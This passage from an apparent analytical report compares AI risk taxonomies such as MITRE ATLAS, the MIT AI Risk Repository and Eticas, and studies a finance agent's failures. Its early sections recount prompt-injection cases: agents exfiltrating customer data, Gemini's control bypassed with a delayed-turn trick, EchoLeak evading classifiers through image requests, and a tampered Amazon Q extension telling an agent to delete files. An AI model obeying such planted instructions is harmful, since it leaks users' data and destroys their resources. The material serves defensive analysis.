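One case study involves an agent much like the shop's. Zenity, a security company, used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a customer-service agent modelled on one from the consultancy McKinsey. The agent read emails, looked up each customer's history and forwarded the request to a suitable consultant. In 2025 Zenity's researchers sent the agent emails containing planted instructions, and it retrieved private customer data and sent the data out with its email tool.

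In ATLAS's terms, this is LLM Prompt Injection followed by Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. The best-fitting mitigation, Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data, is to block automatic tool use, or ask a person to confirm it, once untrusted text has reached the model. Every email from a customer is untrusted, so this agent would need approval for each message it sent. A less burdensome version would let the agent write only to the company's own consultants, which is all its job required. Either change would be made in the deployment architecture.

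The technique led to a sensible mitigation, but Microsoft probably chose a different one. MITRE reports that the company quickly fixed the issue and that Zenity's prompts stopped working, but that other prompts might still succeed. If Microsoft had restricted the email tool, the wording of the prompt would hardly matter, so it probably improved its detection of hostile text instead. This may be because Microsoft runs the platform for many customers and cannot know whom each agent should be allowed to email, whereas the company that builds an agent can.

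A fix at the right layer can still fail. Google's Gemini had a control of the kind MITRE recommends, which stopped the model from using sensitive tools in any conversational turn where untrusted text arrived. In 2024, the security blog Embrace the Red got around this control by planting instructions that took effect one turn later.

EchoLeak, the best-known attack on a Microsoft Copilot product, is not among the first 58 case studies. A single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the victim opening or clicking anything, and Fortune (2025) called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past a classifier meant to catch planted instructions and a filter meant to remove links, then exploited automatic image loading and a Microsoft service that the application trusted. The security firm Aim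 Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Willison (2025) wrote in June that the fix had reached users.

EchoLeak and Zenity's attack both use prompt injection to steal data, but restricting Copilot's email tool would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left through an image request. A defender needs to know how the data got out as well as how the attacker manipulated the model. ATLAS can represent the route because it divides data theft into several techniques, which gives it an advantage over a single label such as Prompt Injection.

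The repair is clearer in a real incident from July 2025. An attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to add code to an extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The code contained instructions for an agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered extension on 17 July, identified the problem on 23 July, and by 25 July had withdrawn that version and published a clean one. A syntax error kept the malicious code from running.

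Code signing, a defence in ATLAS that lets a computer check where software came from, would probably not have helped, because this extension came from Amazon itself. Withdrawing the extension removed the immediate danger, but preventing a recurrence would mean limiting what such tokens can do. ATLAS's entries on least privilege cover agents and their tools, not the people and tokens that can change a product's source code. Conventional security practice covers those, but a team that thought of the incident only as an attack on an AI agent might not look there.

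Vendors also disagree about who should fix a problem. Pillar Security showed that attackers could hide instructions in the files that configure coding assistants. The company behind Cursor, one such assistant, said the risk was the users' responsibility, while GitHub added a warning to its website for files with hidden text. When Lumia Security extracted login tokens from the memory of desktop chat applications, OpenAI said it was up to Microsoft to patch the behaviour. Microsoft replied that the attack crossed no security boundary, and Anthropic closed the report because the attacker already needed access to the computer. These responses are some of the most useful information in ATLAS for working out who should make a fix, but readers cannot search for them by field.

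### Matching ATLAS against OWASP

*Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compared ATLAS with the OWASP Top 10 by coding 52 ATLAS case studies against OWASP's categories. These seem to be the whole collection, since ATLAS had 52 case studies for most of February and March 2026. The paper found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap. Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the case studies, some vulnerabilities were specific to one modality (a type of input or output, such as images or text), and OWASP had no category for the preparations attackers make.

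The paper's conference classed it as emergent research, so the pattern matters more than any precise measure of overlap. The gaps are plausible given what each list is for. Reading a company's published research to learn which models it uses is a technique in ATLAS, but it isn't a flaw in an application, so OWASP has no reason to list it. ATLAS also includes the case of a man who wore wigs to fool an identity-verification service and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. One would not expect a list about language models to cover that case.

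A mapping like this can show where one list has no counterpart for an entry in the other. It can't show how common a failure is, because MITRE's contributors choose which cases to write up. Cases of OWASP's Misinformation, for example, would probably be rare in any collection of attacks, however often chatbots mislead people. The mapping also can't reveal failures missing from both lists. Even if the lists agreed on every case, that wouldn't show that either label leads to the right fix, because both could send people to the wrong team.

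The results also depend on how finely each list divides its subject. Leung and colleagues matched 55 AI threats, many from OWASP and ATLAS, against 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that direct and indirect prompt injection almost always occur together for insurance purposes, and acknowledge that the total of 55 partly reflects fine divisions. Three people independently coded every pairing, but the published matrix gives only one answer per pairing, so readers cannot see how close the difficult decisions were.

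### Attacks, accidents and priorities

ATLAS's way of sorting is hard to replace for people who have to detect attacks, because a label like "deployment failure" would give them nothing to search for. CyberDefenders gives the example of an attacker who sends many queries to a company's fraud-detection model to copy it. With a shared name for the technique, one company can warn another, and both can look for the same pattern in their logs. Some entries also include advice on where to look. One technique added in June 2026 covers malware that receives its orders through an AI assistant's public website. MITRE notes that controls based on access keys may miss it, and points analysts to automated browsing and unusual web requests.

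Named techniques also make it easier to rehearse attacks. Cunningham and Dotter describe new guidance for simulating them, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Running the same attack before and after a repair gives a team the sort of evidence needed to show that a layer can fix a failure.

ATLAS mostly omits failures that involve no attacker. Leung and colleagues' list of threats includes model drift, in which a model gets worse because the world no longer resembles its training data. The insurer Munich Re has covered drift since 2018. ATLAS mentions it in a mitigation, as a possible sign that someone has tampered with the data. One ATLAS case study covers ChatGPT making up the names of software packages, which is relevant because an attacker could publish malware under an invented name. If the same mistake only made a developer waste time looking for the package,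 it would not be a case for ATLAS.

ATLAS also gives little help with priorities. Its maturity label grades the evidence for a technique as Feasible (it has worked in research), Demonstrated or Realized (attackers have used it). Cunningham and Dotter say that a filter based on this label helps users prioritise threats. That is a reasonable start, but evidence that attackers use a technique does not show that it does much harm. Acquiring public AI models and data is Realized, and taking over a computer through an agent that runs on it is only Demonstrated, though most defenders would worry more about the takeover.

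*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) argues that ATLAS, OWASP and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, each give only a partial view of AI risk. It calls for a common score, so that an organisation could tell whether false answers from a chatbot are more dangerous than drift in a recommendation system. Its method multiplies likelihood by impact and then adjusts for context, drawing on more than 1,200 reported incidents. A common score is needed, but likelihoods based on public reports have the same blind spots as OWASP's incident counts.

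MITRE could fairly reply that ATLAS was never meant to do these things. The word "adversarial" is in its name, and in its red-team entry ATLAS tells organisations to rank threats by their likelihood and severity for the system in question. That seems right, since a technique that could ruin a bank might barely affect a lamp shop. But the reply is less helpful to a company that uses ATLAS as its only register of AI failures. ATLAS lists a technique and several defences for the case where a customer plants a false approval, and nothing for the case where an honest customer gets upset and the agent gives in. The same $100 cap in the payment system would have prevented both refunds.

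## The MIT AI Risk Repository and other academic taxonomies: sorting by harm, cause or responsibility

Academic taxonomies are usually broader than ATLAS, because they are meant to cover everything AI might do wrong, whether or not anyone intended it. The largest collection is the AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It sorts risks by cause and by the area of life they affect, but neither classification has a field for the fix.

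### From 74 documents to one database

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compiles risks from existing classifications. The team searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, leaving out any that covered only one industry or one kind of risk. They found 17,288 records and screened 7,945 of them, using software that put the most promising ones first. Of these, 43 documents qualified, and the team has since added another 31 that experts recommended. They copied out every category and subcategory of risk with its original description, and now have 1,725.

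Each entry is therefore a warning rather than a record of an incident. Two entries may describe the same danger in different words.

The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by entity, intent and timing. Entity is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk through a decision or action. Intent is whether the harm is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each also has an "other" category for mixed or unclear cases.

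The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the risks by cause and 1,506 by domain. Of those coded by cause, 62% occur after deployment and 13% before it. The other 25% span both periods or have no stated time. They attribute 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans. In the first release, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, 65% occurred after deployment and 10% in development, with 51% attributed to AI and 34% to humans. The current release covers a larger and different set of documents, so the smaller share attributed to AI is not evidence that AI has become less dangerous.

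Timing records when a risk occurs, which may be long after the best opportunity to prevent it, so the 62% doesn't show that most fixes belong in the deployment architecture. For example, a model that memorised people's addresses in training will reveal them only once somebody uses it, but the best fix may still be to train it on cleaner data.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI actions through technical standards, but the lamp refund shows that the cause doesn't always determine the remedy. The causal entity is AI if the agent gave in to an upset customer and human if the customer planted a false approval, but the same payment cap works in both cases.

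### One leaked address under both taxonomies

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent about a late delivery, and the agent replies with a stranger's home address. In the domain taxonomy, this clearly falls under subdomain 2.1, which covers AI systems that leak or infer sensitive information. In the causal taxonomy, the entity is AI, the intent is unintentional and the timing is post-deployment.

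These codes are correct, but they fit at least three different leaks. The model might have memorised the address in training, which is a problem in the weights. The agent's software might have carried over part of an earlier customer's conversation, which is a problem in the scaffold. Or the order-lookup tool might let the agent open any customer's record, in which case the shop should change the deployment architecture.

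| What the shop needs to know | Where the taxonomies record it |
|---|---|
| What kind of harm occurred | Domain taxonomy, subdomain 2.1 |
| Whether somebody caused the leak on purpose | Causal taxonomy, entity and intent |
| Whether the system was already in use | Causal taxonomy, timing |
| Where the address came from | Not recorded |
| Which records the agent could open, and whether it needed them | Not recorded |
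| Who can change the part at fault | Not recorded |
| How serious the leak is, and how likely to recur | Not recorded |

If a customer had tricked the agent into revealing the address, the entity would change to human and the intent to intentional. The shop would then know to look for an attacker, but the lookup tool might need the same repair.

A database of published warnings cannot contain the details of one shop's permissions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, also has an Incident Tracker that classifies reported incidents by domain and cause and adds the severity of the harm and the alleged developer. The developer's name is a first step toward finding who has to make the fix, but it would be the wrong name if the tracker listed the company that trained the model and the fault was in the shop's own lookup tool.

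The codes may also be less reliable than they look. A single reviewer coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether independent users would classify new risks the same way.

### Causes listed among effects

Slattery and colleagues intended one taxonomy to cover causes and the other, the domain taxonomy, to cover effects. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) objected that some categories in the domain taxonomy are also causes, giving the seventh domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations, as an example.

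The 2026 version also mixes effects with causes. Environmental harm is an effect, but the two subdomains listed just before it are causes. Competitive dynamics might lead companies to release unsafe systems, and governance failure is a lack of adequate oversight. Someone coding the leaked address could reasonably choose privacy, because of what happened, or lack of robustness, because of why it happened, but the team assigns each risk to only one subdomain.

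Gipiškis and colleagues propose a taxonomy of harms with no causes in it, and a separate description of each risk's source. The harms are either direct, such as a privacy violation, or side effects of building and running AI, such as energy use. The description of the source keeps MIT's entity, intent and timing and adds two dimensions:

- **Failure dynamics** separates an isolated malfunction from a failure that arises when several parts interact. In the 2010 Flash Crash, trading algorithms that each worked as intended helped to cause a brief collapse in share prices.
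- **Technical attributes** separates harm that occurs because an AI system is capable of something from harm that occurs because it does something badly. Capabilities may be inherent in the model or come from external tools.

The distinction between inherent and external capabilities helps in choosing a remedy, because a shop can take away a tool much more easily than it can change a model. Gipiškis and colleagues also link some of the dimensions to particular measures, such as identity checks on customers to deter intentional misuse. But all the technical inadequacies they list concern training or its data. The list, which they say may be incomplete, has no obvious place for a badly written instruction or an overly broad permission, the faults a shop is most able to correct.

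Their taxonomy of harms also includes some causes, such as autonomous weapons and deepfakes, which are means of doing harm. They see no obvious best way to organise a long list of risk sources, and they think a complete list matters more than a tidy one.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, argues that most catalogues mix up three kinds of entry: harms, such as discriminatory outcomes; mechanisms, such as dataset bias; and causes or interventions, such as a lack of diversity in the development team. An auditor has to keep them apart because the harm determines what to measure, the mechanism determines how to test for it, and the cause determines what to recommend. The paper also criticises the MIT repository for mixing them, but accepts that a collection drawn from so many sources will inherit the problem.

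Each of the 70 subcategories in the Eticas taxonomy is a harm, with a separate list of the mechanisms through which it appears. Leakage of sensitive information has four mechanisms: the model can reveal something that a user entered earlier, reproduce its training data, mix up different customers' data, or give away its system prompt. These would distinguish an address memorised in training from one that an earlier customer typed into the chat, and only the first clearly calls for action by the model's developer. It is less clear which mechanism would cover a leak through a lookup tool with excessive access.

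Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published test results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, to show why the mechanism matters. The tests put email addresses into the model's context and then asked for them. The model disclosed none when it had seen no examples of disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Eticas gives its worst severity score to disclosure rates of 60% or more, but for memorised training data the threshold is 30%. The threshold is lower because people who type in their own data have some idea that they are exposing it, whereas people whose data was in the training set do not.

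The result is an E, the lowest grade, which does not show what to repair. An entry has fields for the harm, its mechanisms, the life-cycle stage and the matching parts of other frameworks, but none for the cause or the remedy. Yet recommending a remedy is one of an auditor's three jobs, according to the paper. Eticas also keeps most of its mechanisms private as part of its business, so outsiders can judge only the few it has published as examples.

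### Whose actions, and whose repair

Taxonomies can also sort risks by accountability. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies risks to whole societies, including human extinction, by whose actions lead to the risk, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately.

The person who causes a harm is often not the one who has to make the fix. The customer who plants a false approval is to blame for the loss, but the shop's engineers have to prevent the next one. The question about unity is more useful for finding a fix. If one company's decision creates a risk, that company can reverse the decision. If many companies each contribute a little, and none could prevent the harm by stopping alone, the fix probably has to be a law, a standard or an agreement, all of which belong to the institutional layer.

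A 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues on evaluating generative AI uses three levels: what a system can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects society. These levels help evaluators decide where to look for harm but are less useful for deciding where to prevent it, because the best place to fix a harm that appears only when people use a product may still be the model.

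MIT's companion project classifies mitigations. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including government guidance, research reports and a Californian bill. They tried several groupings, including by the risk addressed and by who would act. They chose a grouping that combined life-cycle stage with whether the mitigation targeted technology or human behaviour, because it accommodated the most mitigations.

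| Category of mitigation | Number | Share | Examples of subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing, staged deployment |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management, protection for whistleblowers |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Incident reporting, users' rights |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model alignment, model security |
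| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | "Avoiding hype" |

Only nine of the 831 proposals are about model alignment, the subcategory closest to a change in the weights. This counts proposals in policy documents, where one idea can appear many times, so it doesn't show how often retraining is the right fix. The categories also don't closely match the remedy layers. As in ATLAS, one category includes both changes to the model and controls around it.

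The mitigation taxonomy doesn't yet link each risk to its mitigations. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly connect their mitigations to risks, and four make no connection at all. Saeri and colleagues call mapping risks to mitigations a critical next step. Until someone does it, a shop that has classified its leak under subdomain 2.1 can't use the taxonomy to look up the fix.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, approached the problem from the other end, by looking at how people responded to real incidents. They collected 9,705 news articles, used a prompted language model to extract the responses described in 6,893 of them, and sorted these with an extended version of the MIT taxonomy. About 40% of the 23,994 labels they assigned were for kinds of response that the original lacked. They added four categories:

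- corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a feature
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

The last category shows that a response doesn't always fix the problem, since a company can respond by denying that the problem exists. Journalists are also more likely to cover some responses, such as a lawsuit, than others, such as a corrected permission setting.

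### One user's list of 22 failures

The proposal closest to sorting by remedy is Beyer (2026), *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It describes 22 patterns of failure from more than 660 hours of legal work with Anthropic's Claude. Beyer had not worked with AI before, and began naming the mistakes to catch them sooner. Each pattern has a cause type, and each cause type has a place where "the fix lives". The last column below is this report's interpretation of which remedy layer each fix belongs to.

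| Cause type | Where Beyer places the fix | Patterns | Remedy layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training artifact | Training data, fine-tuning | 7 | Weights |
| Architectural | Model architecture, handling of context | 6 | Mostly weights |
| Design tension | Design priorities, rewards used in training | 3 | Weights |
| Emergent | Interaction design, monitoring, human review | 3 | Scaffold, deployment |
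| Context-dependent | Management of context and sessions | 2 | Scaffold |

The remaining pattern, in which the AI repeats a corrected mistake in later sessions, has two cause types, training artifact and context-dependent.

So 16 of the 22 patterns point mainly to the model. In the open-source projects that Shah and colleagues studied, no root cause was a defect in the weights. The two studies looked at different systems, but the contrast also suggests that people tend to find causes in the part they can see. A maintainer works with the code around a model, while someone using a chat window sees little except the model's replies.

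Beyer argues that existing frameworks leave out the user. The US standards agency NIST writes for institutions that manage risk and Microsoft writes for engineers, so a person who has just received a bad answer has no useful way to report it. According to Beyer, NIST's "confabulation" and Microsoft's "hallucinations" each combine six patterns that need different responses. One is inventing a fact to fill a gap. Another is confirming an earlier mistake when asked to check it, in which case asking again makes things worse.

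The complaint about vocabulary is persuasive, since "it hallucinated" gives a developer very little to work with. But the complaint goes too far as a criticism of taxonomies in general, because MIT's fifth domain covers human-computer interaction, including overreliance on AI. That domain describes what can happen to users, though, and doesn't help them describe an error.

The 22 patterns are weak evidence about where fixes belong. They come from one person, one AI system and one project, and Beyer acknowledges that nobody has measured whether independent raters would agree on the labels. Errors were recorded only if they were annoying enough to interrupt the work. A second task, a simulated negotiation, produced more than 40 additional error codes, so the original list may not transfer well. The scheme also uses the letter T for two different patterns, repeated mistakes in the main table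 and Retrospective Coherence Bias in the discussion.

That second pattern casts doubt on the cause types. Beyer found that when Claude explained one of its own mistakes, it tended to give a coherent but wrong justification. Yet Beyer developed the categories partly by asking Claude what type of mistake it had made. A user can see that a model has dropped an instruction, but can't tell from the conversation whether training or architecture caused it.

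Two of Beyer's examples let readers compare the tag with the repair. In one, Claude supplied a legal citation with a false reference and the wrong outcome, then elaborated on it when asked how the case supported the argument. Beyer classifies this as a training artifact, which puts the fix in the weights, but a search of a legal database exposed the error. In the other, Claude adopted the opposing party's names for six legal claims, and the mistake spread through twelve files over twenty sessions. Beyer classifies this as context-dependent and corrected it by giving Claude a table of the right names, so the repair was in the scaffold, where the tag placed it. The tag for the citation may still be right about what a developer should do, but it would not have helped the user, who had a document to file.

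### Why people sort by harm

Many people must make decisions about AI before anyone knows how to fix a failure, and for them the harm is the most useful thing to know. A regulator deciding whether a hospital may use a system, for example, needs to know what could happen to patients. Slattery and colleagues suggest that their repository can make vague legal terms such as "high-risk" more specific. Gipiškis and colleagues write that deciding which risks are acceptable is partly a moral judgement, and that a company's safety team should take into account what society finds acceptable when making it. The public can form a view about leaked addresses much more easily than about the permissions of a lookup tool.

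An insurer also has to know which losses a policy might cover. Engineering details affect the policy's price, but a claim for a leaked address costs the insurer money whichever component leaked it. The person who lives there needs to know that a stranger has the address, and can take precautions without knowing whether the fault was in the weights or the scaffold.

Sorting by harm also makes omissions easier to find. The documents in the MIT repository cover an average of eight of the 24 subdomains. Only 7% of them discuss risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and 3% discuss the welfare of AI systems. A list organised by remedy would make such gaps harder to find, because a danger with no known fix would have no natural place in it. For example, people can agree that they want to prevent the harm in subdomain 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals, even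 though they disagree about whether better training, external controls or a halt to development would prevent it.

Regulators and insurers also need to know how likely and how severe each harm is, and the repository records neither. The MIT AI Risk Initiative collects expert judgements of severity separately, along with views on who is responsible. It has also built a prototype, the AI Risk Navigator, that connects risks, incidents, laws and mitigations. Connecting records this way lets people sort by both harm and remedy. The shop could record the leaked address as a privacy harm immediately and add the remedy layer later.

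## A financial research agent: twenty failures sorted by who owns the fix

Beyer said where each mistake had to be fixed, but could see only one side of a chat window. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* attempts the same with a complete record of what an agent did. Its six authors, all at the Italian company Alomana, took 20 failed runs of a financial research agent and assigned each to the layer whose owner would have to fix it. They argue that a bank needs this information and cannot get it from a test score. If compliance staff write the agent's instructions and engineers maintain its tools, neither group can tell from a low score whether it has work to do.

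### The agent and its questions

*Finance Agent v2* is a benchmark of questions about listed American companies, run by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. One question asks for the difference between Home Depot's and Lowe's inventory efficiency, which an agent has to work out from their filings. Vals AI publishes 27 of the questions along with a ready-made agent.

In the Alomana study, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had seven tools. Six let it search the web, search the US regulator's database of company filings, open pages, look up share prices, use a calculator and submit an answer. The seventh passed stored filings to a second language-model call, which extracted the information the agent requested. The researchers' only change to the agent was to replace a paid search index with the regulator's own search.

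They set aside 18 questions for development and nine for testing, with no company in both groups. Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked the answers against the benchmark's criteria. In seven runs on the development questions, the unchanged agent met between 105 and 123 of the 149 criteria, so an apparent improvement of a dozen criteria could easily be luck.

The agent attempted each of the nine test questions three times, producing 27 trajectories (recorded sequences of an agent's steps on one task), of which 20 failed. It answered two questions perfectly every time, so all 20 failures come from the other seven. A failed answer could still be mostly right. On a question about VSE Corporation, all three runs count as failures, although the agent met 23 of 27 criteria across them.

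### Four layers and a fixed table

The study uses four layers, each with an owner. The last column, which matches them to the remedy layers, is an interpretation.

| Layer in the study | What it covers | Owner | Remedy layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The agent's instructions | Whoever writes its policy | Scaffold |
| Tool | Interfaces, tool descriptions, parsing of output, state kept between steps | Platform engineer | Scaffold |
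| Data | What reaches the model's context: sources, retrieval, truncation, stale material | Data owner | Scaffold, deployment |
| Model | The model itself, given the right instructions, tools and facts | Model risk team | Weights |

Most of the scheme divides the scaffold among different teams, a finer breakdown that OWASP's readers would also find useful. It leaves out institutions and barely covers deployment, which suits an agent that only reads public documents and so has few permissions to remove. The shop in the lamp refund example would need another layer for the cap in its payment system.

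The researchers assigned failures to layers using a program called AloLab and a fixed table, rather than reading each trajectory and picking a layer themselves. In AloLab, a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reads the record of a run and lists the kinds of failure it finds. For each kind, it gives the decisive step, the level at which to make a fix, and the harness component involved, if any. The table, which the researchers wrote before the model saw any test trajectories, then converts the fix level and component into a layer.

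| Fix level | Component | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Any | Policy |
| Prompt | None | Policy or model, by Rule M |
| Skill | Any or none | Policy |
| Tool description | Any or none | Tool |
| Orchestration | Action, observation or state | Tool |
| Orchestration | Context | Data |
| Orchestration | Control, verification or none | Policy |
| Architecture | Context | Data |
| Architecture | Any other, or none | Tool |

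The analyser can also report a "data issue", meaning the benchmark question is faulty. A trajectory is excluded from the count if that is its only problem.

"Model" is not among the fix levels. The analyser can recommend changing a prompt or a tool, but it has no way to recommend changing the agent's model. A failure can reach the model layer only through the second row, where the analyser wants a different prompt and names no component. Rule M then assigns the failure to the model if two conditions hold:

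- The analyser names no missing or wrong instruction.
- The decisive step is one that the model wrote itself (reasoning, a message or the final answer), and the facts it needed were already in its context.

Otherwise the failure goes to policy. The researchers call the model the residual class, for failures that a different model would fix and no change to the harness would. The other classes cover a great deal, and a failure is assigned to the model only if it fits no other row of the table and meets both conditions. When either condition is in doubt, whoever wrote the instructions is responsible for the fix.

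### Rule M and the VSE question

In the first run of the VSE question, the decisive step was the final answer. The analyser labelled the failure an instruction violation, with a prompt-level fix and no component, so Rule M applied. The instruction existed, since the agent had broken it, and the model wrote the final answer itself when it already had the facts. Both conditions held, so the failure was assigned to the model.

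In the second run, the decisive step was again the final answer and the label was again instruction violation, but the analyser recorded "verification" as the component. The table sends any prompt failure that has a component recorded straight to policy, so Rule M did not apply. That one field in the analyser's output determined whether the model risk team or the author of the instructions got the work. The third run also went to policy, after the analyser placed the decisive step at a tool's result.

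The agent made different mistakes in different runs. In one it rounded 60.41 basis points to 60, and in another it divided by the revenue of one business segment instead of the whole company's. The rounding error is an example of how hard it is to draw the boundary between policy and model. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, the previous version of the benchmark told agents to give answers to two decimal places. If the current prompt still contains that line, its author could do little more than repeat it or add a step for checking the answer. Whether repeating an instruction the model ignored counts as a fix depends on how "fix" is defined.

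### Thirteen policy, three tool, four model

Of the 20 failures, 13 were assigned to the policy layer, four to the model, three to tools and none to data. The layer assigned to the same question often changed from one run to the next.

| Question about | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASP Isotopes | Policy | Tool | Policy |
| Salesforce | Model | Policy | Policy |
| Caesars Entertainment | Tool | Policy | Tool |
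| Three aircraft and engine lessors | Policy | Policy | Model |
| Marriott and Wyndham | Model | Policy | Passed |
| Pfizer | Policy | Policy | Policy |
| VSE | Model | Policy | Policy |

Only the Pfizer question kept its label throughout. The model was responsible for three of the seven failures in the first run and none of the seven in the second. The researchers attribute this change to the component field, which the analyser filled in for most prompt failures in one run and left empty for most in the other.

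The published list of verdicts allows a rough check on how much depends on the field for a verification component. Rule M decided only eight of the 20 cases and assigned four of them to the model. Another seven went to policy because the analyser had filled in that field. If it had left the field empty in all seven, the model's total could have risen to six, because two of those cases had a decisive step of the kind that Rule M accepts. The researchers also report a looser reading of the rule, in which a wrong figure that the model types into the calculator counts as the model's own work. That reading alone raises the total from four to five, and combined with seven empty fields it could raise the total to 11. Six and 11 are upper limits, because the cases might not have met the rule's other requirements, but they mean that the model's minority share is less secure than the published range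 of four to five suggests.

The data layer's count is zero because the table assigns a failure there only if the analyser recommends changing the orchestration or the architecture and also names context as the component, and no failure had that combination. The analyser did name context twice, but it put one fix in the prompt and the other in a tool description, so those failures went to policy and tools. In another case, the agent opened a company's annual report for 2024 although the 2025 report was in the same search results. The analyser recommended an instruction to check the period, so this failure went to policy, though many people would call it a stale-data problem. The researchers say the zero is not evidence that retrieval never failed.

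### Who erred and who owns the remedy

To check the analyser, the researchers gave the same 20 trajectories to four other language models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.5. These blind readers received the question, the agent's instructions, the marks and the trajectory, but nothing from the analyser. Each identified what had gone wrong, at which step, and which layer was responsible. Claude Opus 5 then compared the explanations in unlabelled pairs and judged whether they described the same fault.

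| Comparison | Analyser and readers | Readers with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Same fault | 75 of 80 | 112 of 120 |
| Decisive step within five steps | 45 of 80 | 84 of 120 |

So the analyser was about as good as an independent reader at identifying what had gone wrong, and somewhat worse at identifying where. One of the five disagreements concerned the ASP Isotopes question, which asked about years ending in February although the company reports by calendar year. The requested figures were for Renergen, a company that ASP Isotopes had agreed to buy, and in one run the agent's search had returned the document containing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the question as faulty, and for a time the researchers did too. Agreement among readers is good evidence about a fault, but these readers were all language models and could share a misunderstanding.

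The labels for layers were very different. The readers chose the model in 66 of 80 cases, tools in six, data in four and a faulty question in three. They chose policy only once, although the table lists 13 of the 20 failures under it.

The researchers say this happened because the readers judged who erred, whereas the table records who owns the fix. They note that in 12 of its 20 labels, Claude Opus 5 quoted an instruction that the agent had violated and still chose the model. The distinction itself is sound, since an agent that opens the wrong year's report has made a mistake, but a line in its instructions might prevent a repeat.

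This explanation of the 66 labels is not very convincing, though. The protocol for the blind check defined the layer as the owner of the remedy, so the readers were given the same question as the researchers. They may have ignored the definition, as language models sometimes do. But under Rule M, a violated instruction is also a reason to assign the failure to the model, because it shows that no instruction was missing. A reader who quoted a violated instruction and chose the model may have followed much the same reasoning as Rule M, without the table rows that send most prompt failures to policy first.

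The researchers present the layer as a matter of their own definition, and they show that others can apply it. A second reader who received Rule M, the trajectory and the decisive step reached the same verdict in all eight cases where the rule applied. That agreement makes the rule usable for counting. It doesn't show that new instructions would have prevented any of the failures in the policy column, and it doesn't cover the 12 cases that the table settled without Rule M. Almost everyone agreed about the faults, and the rule determined the layer. As a definition, the rule can't be called false, but a bank that acts on the label is predicting that a change in that layer will work.

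The analyser was weakest at that kind of prediction. On the Caesars question, it predicted that correcting one decision would put every later calculation right, but in another run the agent had made that decision correctly and still failed all eight criteria. The researchers also had two models analyse one development run a total of 12 times. In that run, the agent had answered a question about Amazon using the filing for the wrong period. The analyses variously recommended fixing the prompt, the orchestration, the architecture or a tool description, so the fixed table could assign one mistake to three different owners.

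### What happened when the software changed the agent

AloLab also makes repairs, which are better evidence about a remedy than labels are. In each round it picks one of the analyser's findings, changes one part of the agent, runs the development questions again, and keeps the change if the result passes a threshold. It can edit the agent's instructions or tool descriptions, switch tools on or off, replace either of the two models, or rewrite the second model's instructions. The researchers ran this process once to cut costs and once to improve accuracy, then ran each final version three times on the nine test questions.

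| Version | Criteria met on the test questions | Change in points (95% interval) | Cost relative to the original (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 171 of 270 | – | 1 |
| Changed to cut cost | 161 of 270 | −3.7 (−8.9 to +1.1) | 0.34 (0.22 to 0.58) |
| Changed to improve accuracy | 175 of 270 | +1.5 (−5.3 to +7.2) | 1.08 (0.84 to 1.51) |

Three runs of the test questions cost $71.17 with the original agent and $24.27 with the cheaper one. The saving is real, since the whole interval for the change in cost lies below the variation between identical runs. Nearly all of it came from the tool that reads filings, where AloLab had replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. AloLab made the replacement because of a separate finding about spending, that the tool's calls to the second model accounted for at least 74% of the cost of every question the analyser sampled.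 The saving therefore does not confirm the 13 policy verdicts, which concern wrong answers.

The replacement also shows that a layer's owner is not always the one you would expect. Replacing a model changes the weights, but whoever configures this agent can do it without asking a developer to train anything. A company that can choose among models can therefore do more about a failure caused by the model than a company tied to one supplier.

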